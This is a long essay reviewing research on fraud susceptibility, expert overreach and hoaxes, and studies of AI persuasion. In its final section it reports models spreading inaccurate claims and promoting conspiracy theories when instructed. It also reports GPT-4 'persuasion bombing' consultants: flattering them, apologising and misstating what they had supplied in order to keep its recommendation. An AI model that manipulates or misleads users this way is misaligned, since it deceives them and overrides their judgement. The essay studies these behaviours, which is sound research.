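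The psychologists suggest that many non-victims report little effort because they throw scam letters away after a glance. Victims also spent their effort on material that the scammer had written, much as the historians stayed on a misleading website and studied its references. The psychologists therefore doubt that urging people to read offers more carefully would help, and they recommend teaching people to recognise a scam at a glance.

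Several victims had also kept their plans from their families. One woman didn't tell her husband because he would probably have called her a fool. She seems to have half suspected that the offer was a scam. People who hide an offer lose the benefit of another person's judgement, which is the best protection available to someone outside their field.

The imitation scam provides no evidence about knowledge, but it suggests that some people are easier to persuade than others. About 15% of the 947 people who replied had responded to a scam before, and this group showed more interest in the mock prize draw whichever version they received. A larger prize increased people's interest only if they could see from the start that the letter was part of a research project. People may therefore be poor at predicting what would tempt them, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask them to predict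 it.

### When financial knowledge goes with safety

A later American survey suggests the opposite. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) covers 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. The FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the body that oversees US brokerage firms, funded the work. The researchers grouped respondents by how far the scam had got and gave them a five-question quiz on personal finance.

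| What happened | Share of people | Average quiz score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored or rejected the scam | 47% | 3.3 |
| Engaged with it but lost no money | 30% | 3.0 |
| Lost money | 23% | 2.7 |

People who lost money knew less about finance, though the gap between the top and bottom groups was only about half a question. General education made little or no difference. Knowing about the type of scam mattered more. Only 9% of people who had heard of it lost money, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. In another survey, the FINRA Foundation found that people who could name frauds based on threats were less likely to report having lost money to a scam.

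These are associations, so something other than knowledge may have protected people. Victims were also poorer and lonelier on average, and someone who urgently needs money or has nobody to consult may take a risk that others would not. Other people can also protect a target who knows nothing about scams. When a bank clerk, shop assistant or other third party tried to stop a scam, 51% of targets avoided losing money.

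The survey also provides little evidence about investment fraud, which accounted for less than 2% of the cases. DeLiema and colleagues note that two earlier studies of investment fraud found the opposite pattern, with more victims among people who knew more about finance. The type of fraud probably matters, because a fake tax demand works best on someone who doesn't know how the tax office operates, while a fake oil investment appeals to someone who already buys investments.

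### Who receives the offer

People can fall victim more often than others without being easier to fool, because fraudsters may approach them more often. Suppose fraudsters target 1,000 investors and 1,000 people who don't invest:

| Invented group | Approached | Fall for the approach | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 investors | 400 (40%) | 10% | 40 |
| 1,000 non-investors | 100 (10%) | 20% | 20 |

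Investors make up two thirds of the 60 victims because they receive four times as many approaches as non-investors, even though each approach is half as likely to work on them. A researcher who interviewed only victims could easily conclude, wrongly, that knowing about investments makes people gullible.

An investor's overall risk of being defrauded is 4% and a non-investor's is 2%, so a regulator with limited money has good reason to warn investors. But to find out whether knowledge protects people, researchers need to know what happened to everyone who received an offer, including those who turned it down.

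Christine Kieffer and Gary Mottola of the FINRA Foundation tried to allow for this using a survey of 1,721 Americans aged 40 or over, 10% of whom had been victims of investment fraud. Their study is a chapter in *Financial Decision Making and Retirement Security in an Aging World*, edited by Mitchell, Hammond and Utkus (2017). They first compared victims with non-victims by age, sex, income and education. They then added financial literacy and some attitudes, and finally the number of types of fraudulent investment that each person remembered being offered.

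In the raw figures, victims were more likely to be older, male, well paid and college-educated. Men had 1.72 times the odds of being a victim that women had, and graduates had 1.42 times the odds of non-graduates. After the researchers allowed for the number of offers people had received, these ratios fell to 1.02 and 1.00, which means effectively no difference. Fraudsters had approached some groups more often. Men had received 36% more types of offer than women, and graduates 33% more than non-graduates.

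Financial literacy was different. Before adjustment for offers, each extra correct answer on the quiz multiplied a person's odds of being a victim by 1.40. After adjustment, the figure was 1.19, still statistically significant. For someone with a 10% chance of being a victim, one more correct answer would correspond to a chance of about 13.5% on the first estimate and 11.7% on the second. Unequal targeting therefore accounts for much, but perhaps not all, of the link between financial knowledge and investment fraud.

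Kieffer and Mottola suggest that overconfidence could explain what remains, but they did not test this. Other possible explanations are that people who know about finance have more money to lose, and that they are better at realising afterwards that an investment was a fraud, while others put the loss down to bad luck.

The count of fraudulent offers may be inaccurate because it depends on people recognising and remembering them. Fraudsters also share lists of people who have paid before, so receiving more offers can be a result of becoming a victim as well as a cause. Adjusting for the number of offers would then remove part of a real difference between groups. Rand, McCrae and Martin (2024), in *Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims*, found that financially literate investors and overconfident ones both shared several characteristics with fraud victims, but shared characteristics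 are weaker evidence than actual cases of fraud.

### A guaranteed 25% a year

Researchers can study fraud without waiting for real cases by giving everyone the same offer. Fontes, Valdes and colleagues (2026), in *Confident you can detect financial fraud?*, asked 1,004 American adults whether they would put money into an investment that promised a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25% a year for five years, enough to triple their money. The high return and the guarantee are two standard warning signs of fraud, because no honest seller can promise high returns without risk.

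Even so, 63% of people said they would definitely or probably invest. The figure was 72% among investors and 52% among non-investors, although the investors should have known more about what a normal return looks like. 75% of investors also rated their ability to spot fraud highly. This confidence resembles overclaiming, but here a mistake could cost them their savings.

People with higher incomes missed the warning signs more often but were less likely to have lost money to fraud. Among people with household incomes of at least $100,000, 74% missed the warning signs and 10% had lost money to any kind of fraud in the past year. Among those with incomes below $50,000, the figures were 58% and 19%. More educated people also had fewer losses. Someone who would like a 25% return may say yes in a survey but still check the seller before sending money, and most fraud doesn't involve investments.

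The answer options also seem to have mattered. In a survey reported in October 2025, the FINRA Foundation put the same offer to 2,861 investors, who could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". Half said yes, compared with 72% in the later survey. The two surveys recruited people differently, but the option to answer "probably yes" in the later one may have drawn in some people who would otherwise have said they didn't know.

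In the larger survey, 36% of investors who knew a lot about investing would have taken the offer, compared with 49% of those who knew little. The risk therefore seems to come with being an investor rather than with understanding investments. The overall figure was 50%, which implies that some investors with middling knowledge said yes more often than either group. That would fit the evidence that a little training raises confidence faster than competence, though the Foundation's announcement gives no separate figure for these investors.

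### Investors who follow social media

*Finfluencer Followers and Social Media Scrollers* (Ko, Green and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to study the 29% of investors who relied on social media or message boards when choosing investments. These investors knew slightly less than the others but felt they knew more.

| Measure | Used social media | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a ten-question quiz | 42% | 47% |
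| Rated their own knowledge highly | 63% | 53% |
| Said a fraudster had targeted them in the past year | 13% | 3% |
| Lost money, among those targeted | 68% | 29% |
| Would take the 25% offer | 69% | 42% |

Here the researchers had figures for both how often fraudsters targeted people and how often those people lost money. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall loss rate of about 9% for social media users and 1% for the rest. Users were roughly four times as likely to report that a fraudster had targeted them, and a little over twice as likely to lose money when one did, so the difference in targeting contributed more to the gap.

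Only 6% of the sample reported being targeted, so the figures for losses come from roughly 110 social media users and 60 other investors. Many people probably ignored mass emails and texts. If non-users forgot the fraud attempts they had ignored, the true share that succeeded against them would be lower than 29%.

Part of the difference in the last row comes from non-users being more willing to admit doubt. Among non-users, 37% didn't know or preferred not to say whether they would take the offer, compared with 13% of social media users. Among people who answered yes or no, about 79% of users and 67% of non-users said yes, which narrows the gap from 27 percentage points to 12. Answering "don't know" is sensible for someone who can't judge an investment, and social media users did it less often although they knew no more than non-users.

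Social media users also did more research. They relied on an average of 7.6 of ten other sources of information, compared with 4.0 for non-users, and 36% had checked a financial professional's background with a regulator, compared with 14% of non-users. Some may have started checking after losing money. Consulting many sources may also have made them feel well informed even where the sources repeated one another. The link between social media and fraud losses remained after Ko and colleagues allowed for age, investment knowledge and other differences, but they could not tell whether social media caused the losses or attracted people who were already taking more risks.

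### How quickly fraud lessons fade

Since knowing about a scam seems to help, teaching people about fraud is an obvious remedy. Burke, Perez-Arce and colleagues (2021) tested it by randomly assigning 2,000 American adults to watch a three-minute video about investment fraud, read the same information, or receive no lesson. The lesson described five tactics, including promises of huge returns, claims of expertise and pressure to act quickly. Three months later, half of those who had received the lesson received it again in the other format.

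Everyone rated how willing they would be to invest in a mixture of fraudulent and legitimate offers, from 1 to 10.

| Lesson | Fraudulent offers | Legitimate offers |
|---|---|---|
| **Straight afterwards** | | |
| None | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Text | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Video | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| **Six months after the first lesson** | | |
| None | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Text only | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Video only | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Both | 5.2 | 4.6 |

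At first, the lessons cut willingness to invest in frauds by more than 40% and in legitimate offers by only 7% to 12%. This suggests people had become better at telling the two apart, rather than just more suspicious of every offer. Some may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, since the test came immediately after a lesson about fraud.

After six months, a single lesson had no reliable effect, but people who had received two lessons were about 10% less willing to invest in frauds than those who had received none. They still found the frauds more attractive than the legitimate offers, which is understandable because a fraudster can promise any return.

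Among people with higher financial literacy, willingness to invest in frauds was 14% lower in those who received two lessons than in similar people who received none. People with low financial literacy showed no reliable benefit. But among people who received no lesson, those with higher financial literacy were no warier of frauds than the rest, scoring 5.9 compared with 5.7. Their knowledge seems to have helped them learn about fraud but not spot it unaided. An engineer offered a fraudulent pension product might likewise be able to follow a good explanation of the trick but not discover it alone.

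Burke and colleagues measured what people said they would do with their savings, not what they did. Their experiment is still better evidence about the remedy than the surveys are, because they randomly chose who received a lesson.

### Linus Pauling and the missing comparison

Individual cases can show how a capable person came to believe something false, which surveys can't. The chemist Linus Pauling's case is among the best documented. Pauling had won two Nobel Prizes, for chemistry and for peace, when the biochemist Irwin Stone wrote to him in 1966 recommending large daily doses of vitamin C. Pauling tried them, felt healthier and seemed to catch fewer colds. His 1970 book, *Vitamin C and the Common Cold*, made the idea famous.

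Stone was sincere, so this was persuasion without manipulation. The evidence was weak, because someone who starts taking a vitamin and then has few colds that winter doesn't know how many they would have had without it. Later trials found that regular vitamin C doesn't stop most people catching colds, though it makes colds slightly shorter.

Pauling then worked on cancer with a Scottish surgeon, Ewan Cameron. In 1976 they reported that 100 patients with advanced cancer who received vitamin C had lived about four times as long as 1,000 similar patients from the same hospital. They had not randomly assigned patients to receive the vitamin, and they counted survival from the day doctors judged a patient beyond ordinary treatment.

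That starting point could mislead. Suppose two patients both die on 1 July. If a doctor gave up on ordinary treatment for one on 1 March and for the other on 1 June, the first would appear to have survived four months and the second only one. If doctors tended to give up earlier on patients who were going to receive vitamin C, the vitamin would look effective even if it did nothing.

The Mayo Clinic ran two randomized, double-blind trials of vitamin C for cancer, published in 1979 and 1985. Neither found a benefit. Pauling objected that most patients in the first trial had already had chemotherapy and that those in the second had stopped taking the vitamin too soon. Cameron had also given some of the vitamin intravenously, which produces much higher blood levels than the Mayo Clinic's capsules, and researchers still study that method. The trials left some questions open, but they removed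 most of the reason for Pauling's confidence.

He lacked skill in clinical trial design. He understood the molecule as well as anyone, which may have made the medical question feel like part of chemistry.

### Project Alpha and knowledge of trickery

Psychical researchers sometimes study people who have a reason to deceive them. In 1979, the aerospace executive James McDonnell gave $500,000 to Washington University in St Louis for research on psychic powers, and the physicist Peter Phillips took charge of the laboratory. The magician James Randi arranged for two teenage conjurors, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, to volunteer as psychics.

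The teenagers used simple tricks. For instance, the researchers identified spoons with removable paper labels, so the teenagers could swap the labels to make it seem that a spoon had changed shape since it was measured. Randi had sent Phillips a list of precautions and offered to help, but Phillips did not accept the offer at first. In 1981, after outside criticism, the laboratory tightened its procedures, and the teenagers' powers mostly disappeared. Randi revealed the hoax, which he called Project Alpha, in 1983.

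Phillips's training in physics gave him little practice at catching cheats. Physicists learn to deal with faulty instruments and random error, but the objects they study don't try to deceive them. Magicians know where people look and what they fail to check, so the relevant expertise here was in conjuring.

Ordinary controls did work once the researchers used them. The researchers could also have asked a magician to examine the procedures, as Ballantyne suggests that people working across fields ask a competent colleague to test their answer. Defenders of the laboratory have stressed how cautious its reports were, so the hoax is better evidence of weak controls than of firm belief in psychic powers.

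### Paul Frampton and the suitcase

The deception of Paul Frampton, a theoretical physicist at the University of North Carolina, required no specialist knowledge. In late 2011 he began exchanging messages with someone who claimed to be a famous swimsuit model. He flew to Bolivia in January 2012 to meet her, but she didn't appear. A man gave him a suitcase that supposedly belonged to her, and he took it to Argentina, where airport police found about two kilograms of cocaine in it.

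Frampton said criminals had tricked him. Prosecutors pointed to his messages about sniffer dogs and the value of cocaine, which he said were jokes. A court convicted him of drug smuggling in November 2012 and sentenced him to four years and eight months. If the court was right, he knew about the drugs, though he was still deceived about the woman. The case is therefore weaker evidence of gullibility than people often assume.

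By his own account, he failed to check who was writing to him and what he was carrying. A video call might have exposed the impostor, and most travellers know not to carry a stranger's luggage. According to Maxine Swann's 2013 article in the New York Times Magazine, a friend had warned him that there could be cocaine in the lining. More knowledge would probably not have helped, because he had already been warned and, like some of the British scam victims, seems to have wanted the offer to be real more than he wanted to test it.

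### Sokal's hoax on *Social Text*

In the best-known academic hoax, the physicist Alan Sokal of New York University deceived humanities scholars at the cultural studies journal *Social Text*. He submitted an article that argued, in dense theoretical language, that quantum gravity had liberating political implications. The article treated physical reality as a social construct and suggested that pi was not really constant. *Social Text* published it in 1996, in a special issue about disputes over science, and Sokal then announced that it was a parody.

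The editors lacked the physics and mathematics to see that many of the article's claims were absurd. The journal did not use outside peer review at the time, and nobody asked another physicist to read the article. A competent one would probably have objected within a few pages, so the editors could have protected themselves by asking for help, without learning any physics.

The editors later said they had found the article odd and had asked Sokal to cut parts of it, but he refused. They published it anyway, partly because they welcomed a physicist's interest in their debate. Sokal had genuine credentials and was writing about his own subject, so a reader who checked only the writer's qualifications, as training about false authority recommends, would have found nothing wrong.

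Sokal combined his job title with jargon, flattering citations and a conclusion he expected the editors to like. As with the Dr Fox lecture, nobody can tell which mattered most. He also tried the hoax on only one journal. To find out whether cultural studies was unusually easy to fool, he would have had to send comparable nonsense to many journals in several fields. Sokal later accepted that getting one parody published proves little about a whole field.

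### The "Nobel disease"

Pauling is also a standard example of the "Nobel disease", a joking name for the tendency of some prizewinners to adopt strange beliefs. *The Nobel Disease* (Basterfield, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2020) discusses several laureates, including Kary Mullis, who invented a widely used method of copying DNA and denied that HIV causes AIDS, and the physicist Brian Josephson, who came to take telepathy seriously.

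Basterfield and colleagues use these cases to argue that intelligence doesn't guarantee critical thinking. They suggest that great success could make people feel that they know everything, or that only others are biased. A laureate who feels this way might be especially prone to epistemic trespassing. Admirers and journalists may encourage it by asking laureates about all kinds of subjects.

The cases show that a brilliant scientist can hold a badly supported belief, but they can't show whether eminence or winning a prize makes this more likely. Basterfield and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether laureates are more prone to such errors than other scientists. By 2020, more than 600 people had won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine. Even 20 documented cases would be only about 3% of them, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for scientists without a prize.

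A list of known cases is especially misleading when some scientists get more publicity than others. Suppose 3% of 600 laureates and 3% of a million other scientists adopt a strange belief, making 18 laureates and 30,000 others. If journalists write about half of the laureates but only one in 10,000 of the others, the public will hear about nine laureates and three other scientists. Laureates would then make up three quarters of the known cases, even though they were no more likely than other scientists to adopt the belief.

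Eminent scientists, like the investors in the earlier example, may also receive more pitches. Someone selling a dubious remedy gains far more from a laureate's endorsement than from an unknown chemist's. Laureates could therefore endorse more bad ideas than their colleagues do, even if they reject a larger share of the ones they hear.

A fairer test would compare laureates with scientists of the same age and field who were nominated for the prize but never won. Researchers would need to search equally hard for strange beliefs in both groups, including those that never reached a newspaper, and record when each belief began. Pauling took up vitamin C in his mid-sixties, about twelve years after his chemistry prize, so his age, his fame and Stone's letter are all possible reasons, and his case alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

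## Studies of people arguing with AI systems

Irwin Stone won Linus Pauling over with a letter about a single vitamin. A chatbot can argue about almost any subject and answer every objection at length within seconds. If the engineer asks a salesman how researchers chose the patients for the back-pain trials, a salesman who doesn't know may hesitate, which is a useful warning. A chatbot set up to promote the treatment will probably answer at once, whether or not the answer is true. Arguments of this kind used to require a talented writer with eccentric beliefs, and Alexander's epistemic learned helplessness is a defence against them.

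Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous numbers of examples. In most studies of their persuasiveness, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a model instructed to persuade them, and rate it again. Researchers usually compare the result with the ratings of people who had an unrelated conversation.

### Packing a conversation with facts

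*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports three experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. About 42,000 British adults took part, many of them more than once. In one experiment, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, whereas a 200-word message from the same model moved them by about 6. A conversation lets the model answer objections, but it also delivers more material than a 200-word message, so either or both could explain the larger effect.

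The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or supplying facts and evidence. Supplying facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to information about each person added less than half a point.

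The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations, a measure they call information density. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded people more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions they tested. The researchers assigned the strategies at random but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations could have contributed.

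An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the 466,769 claims accurate. But accuracy often fell when persuasiveness rose. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The table shows the effects of other changes Hackenburg and colleagues made to the models.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
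|---|---|---|
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Drafting at least 12 replies and sending the one predicted to persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training a model to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to make up facts | −0.7 | −2.5 |

The persuasion figures in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Telling a model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive, so false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds.

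When the researchers combined the most persuasive models, instructions and training, opinions moved by an estimated 15.9 points. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate. That is about seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation across the experiments. If an engineer needed two minutes to look up each claim, checking them all would take about 45 minutes, five times as long as the average conversation.

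### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

If AI persuades by supplying information quickly, slowing it down should remove its advantage over people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this with four experiments and 18,978 conversations. Listeners didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions on ten British policy issues, and how much further AI moved them.

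| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

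The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

This restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Other results point to the number of claims, which predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. This suggests that the AI's success didn't come from length alone, the cue Wood and colleagues studied. But Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether each claim adds something, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person, or whether people treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong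 case. The last explanation would make information density itself a cue.

Listeners also seemed unable to tell when a persuader was giving them false information. Their impression that the persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. In Nguyen's terms, these listeners may have felt that they understood when they did not.

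AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

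### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Most of the issues in these experiments were policy questions, on which people can reasonably disagree. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) instead tested claims that were nearly always false. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. Because they were unsure, the participants are a fair comparison for the engineer, who has no settled view of the back-pain treatment.

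The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o. Claims count as false in the table if an AI fact-checker scored them below 40 out of 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
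| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with an instruction to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the instruction, the model was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. People who heard the case for a conspiracy theory also rated the arguments as stronger and more informative than people who heard the case against it did, and their trust in AI rose more. In the first experiment, however, large changes in belief were more common among people who heard the case against a theory. Of these, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

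Telling the model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two thirds. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't make the case it had been told to make and often argued against the theory. People's belief fell by an average of 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model tried to persuade people with accurate claims and was less successful than without the instruction, though a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that it still raised belief by about 8 points. By that estimate, the conversations in which it didn't argue the case account for a little under half of the overall reduction.

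Accurate claims can therefore still mislead. Costello and colleagues describe how a model can choose suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them, which is called paltering. The drug company representatives did much the same when they made only true statements about rival drugs, and no favourable ones. An engineer who checked every claim in such a conversation might find no errors and still reach a false conclusion.

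In a fourth experiment, the researchers left out the truthfulness instruction and told newer models they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but someone talking to an unfamiliar chatbot can't easily tell whether it would resist them.

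Corrections worked well in the short term. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. A victim outside the laboratory would first have to find out that the AI had misled them.

A quiz with cash prizes is a stricter test because it gives people a reason to get the facts right. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had persuaders try to steer quiz-takers towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Some of the wrong answers were invented, like the finance terms in the overclaiming studies. One question asked whether the Incan or the fictional "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked a written language.

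An AI persuader was better than paid human persuaders at steering quiz-takers towards both right and wrong answers, raising their scores in the first case and lowering them in the second. The quiz-takers knew their partner's advice "may or may not be helpful", so a general warning didn't fully protect them.

### Consultants who challenged an AI's answers

The people in these experiments were mostly members of the public, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and their colleagues instead studied professionals using GPT-4 to help with a business problem. The study involved 244 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group, according to Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026). Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes the 72 who tried to check the model's answers.

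The consultants had to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 of their prompts and sorted the model's replies by the kind of persuasion they contained. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to defend it in increasingly forceful ways:

1. It added statistics and analysis that supported its original conclusion.
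2. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to try harder, but kept the conclusion.
3. If the challenges continued, it combined claims about its own reliability with further arguments and friendlier language.

In one reply, the AI system apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant had not supplied any financial data. The researchers call the whole pattern "persuasion bombing".

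Outsiders ought to ask questions, and Cruz and Lombrozo found that a good follow-up question reduced the appeal of jargon. But their question exposed a gap because the written explanation couldn't change. A chatbot can fill the gap with something that sounds right, so an engineer who asks a sensible question may become more confident without getting better evidence.

It is less clear how often the consultants gave in. Randazzo told Walsh that people in this position are "persuaded — or just simply beaten down enough" to accept the answer, but Walsh gives no figures for how many changed their recommendation or accepted a wrong one. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says only that the flood of data "could" lead users to override their expert judgement. The published descriptions are therefore weak evidence of how the consultants responded, though they are good evidence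 of how GPT-4 replied.

Downes (2026), who writes about education and technology, doubts that the study found a fault. He points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. A business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor, and a model asked to justify an answer can be expected to do so.

The objection about the correct answer is the more serious of the two. If several brands were reasonable investments, defending one was not an error, and giving in to every challenge would have been a worse fault. The age of the model matters too, because the experiments with newer models show that they persuade people well when instructed to, but don't show that they defend mistaken answers without being asked.

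Walsh relays advice that individuals should check facts outside the chat, a form of lateral reading, and ask for neutral answers instead of confident ones. Organisations are advised to use a separate AI system to criticise the first one's answers. Studies of fact-checkers give some support to checking elsewhere, but a second AI may repeat the first one's errors if the two were trained on similar text.

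Many people may not challenge an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people described an AI's position as fixed, so they may have seen little point in arguing with it. Most people who use a chatbot know it is an AI, so experiments that hide this could underestimate how persuasive chatbots are in ordinary use.

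### Whether knowing the subject helps

There is little direct evidence on whether domain expertise protects people from a persuasive AI. The closest result in the 2026 debating study compares listeners by how much they already knew about the issue. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew less and 5.4 points among those who knew more, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

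These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how far AI moved each group. If the human persuaders moved both groups by 7 points, then AI moved the less knowledgeable group by 14 points and the more knowledgeable group by 12.4, which would mean knowledge gave modest protection. But if AI moved both groups by 14 points, then knowledge gave no protection against AI, and the human persuaders moved the more knowledgeable group further than the less knowledgeable one. Someone can also know more about a policy than other survey participants and still know far less than a specialist.

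Costello and colleagues found that people with more education were slightly harder to persuade. The difference was small and only just statistically significant, in an analysis that looked at many characteristics. Trust in AI mattered more, with people who trusted it changing their beliefs further. Frequent users of AI were more resistant. These results combine shifts towards conspiracy theories with shifts away from them. Someone whose beliefs change less in both directions is more stubborn, but not necessarily better at telling true claims from false ones.

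A small survey described in USC Annenberg's *AI proves ‘Those who know, know’* asked people in the media and education to tell true climate headlines from false ones written by AI. People who knew the subject well, particularly journalists, got all seven right, while some of the others scored between zero and two. This fits the evidence that biology students catch more errors in biology than history students do.

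But USC Annenberg doesn't report how many people took part or how the researchers decided who was an expert. If each question offered two choices, guessing would produce three or four correct answers on average, so scores of zero to two are surprisingly low. The participants also judged single headlines, so the study didn't test how people respond in a back-and-forth argument. The researchers didn't test the climate experts on another subject either.

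None of these studies had specialists argue with an AI both inside and outside their field. The study of consultants comes closest to testing specialists who receive bad advice about their own kind of work, but it used a single business problem, which may have had no right answer.

A simple calculation shows why the result is hard to predict. In Cantor and Marsh's experiment, experts caught about two thirds of the errors in their own field. At that rate, a specialist would miss about two of the seven false claims an AI makes in a highly persuasive conversation. But the specialist would almost certainly catch at least one, which might be enough to make them distrust the rest. An outsider who caught one false claim in ten would have about a 50% chance of noticing any of the seven. A large number of claims could therefore overwhelm an outsider while giving a specialist more chances to see that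 something is wrong. The calculation assumes that catching one error doesn't affect the chance of catching another, and it leaves out the AI's reply when someone points out an error.

Researchers could ask doctors and engineers to discuss medical and engineering claims with an AI, using equal numbers of true and false claims. The AI would argue for half of the true claims and half of the false ones, and against the rest. Participants would then judge each claim. The results would show whether a doctor's ability to tell true claims from false ones holds up better in medicine than in engineering, and whether resistance to the AI is more than a general tendency to say no.

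### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI now persuades people better than human experts do in experiments, but says there is no evidence of it working "in the wild". Tadepalli argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can use AI this way, the effects ought to be visible by now. The essay's subtitle suggests that they aren't because AIs "can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". Researchers pay participants to have these conversations, and most people would not choose to discuss politics with an AI.

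According to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Science news feature, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. Even if the conversation moved each of those 73 people by 13 points, the average shift across all 8,000 would be about 0.1 points.

Simon likewise argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is much smaller than might be expected from the low cost of running a chatbot, because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

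The lack of visible effects is weaker evidence than it may seem. The 2026 debating study cites reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations. An effect of a point or two on public opinion would be hard to separate from everything else in an election, and a covert operation has no reason to publish its results. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI probably doesn't outdo professionals in the real world, but says it is "surprisingly difficult to know" how persuasive current systems are.

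The sceptics focus mostly on voters who don't want to talk to a chatbot. An engineer who asks one about a back-pain treatment is already giving it their attention, as were the consultants who asked GPT-4 for help. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't told to sell the treatment, but a clinic could put one on its website that is. AI's effects fading over several months would not help an engineer who pays for the treatment the same afternoon.
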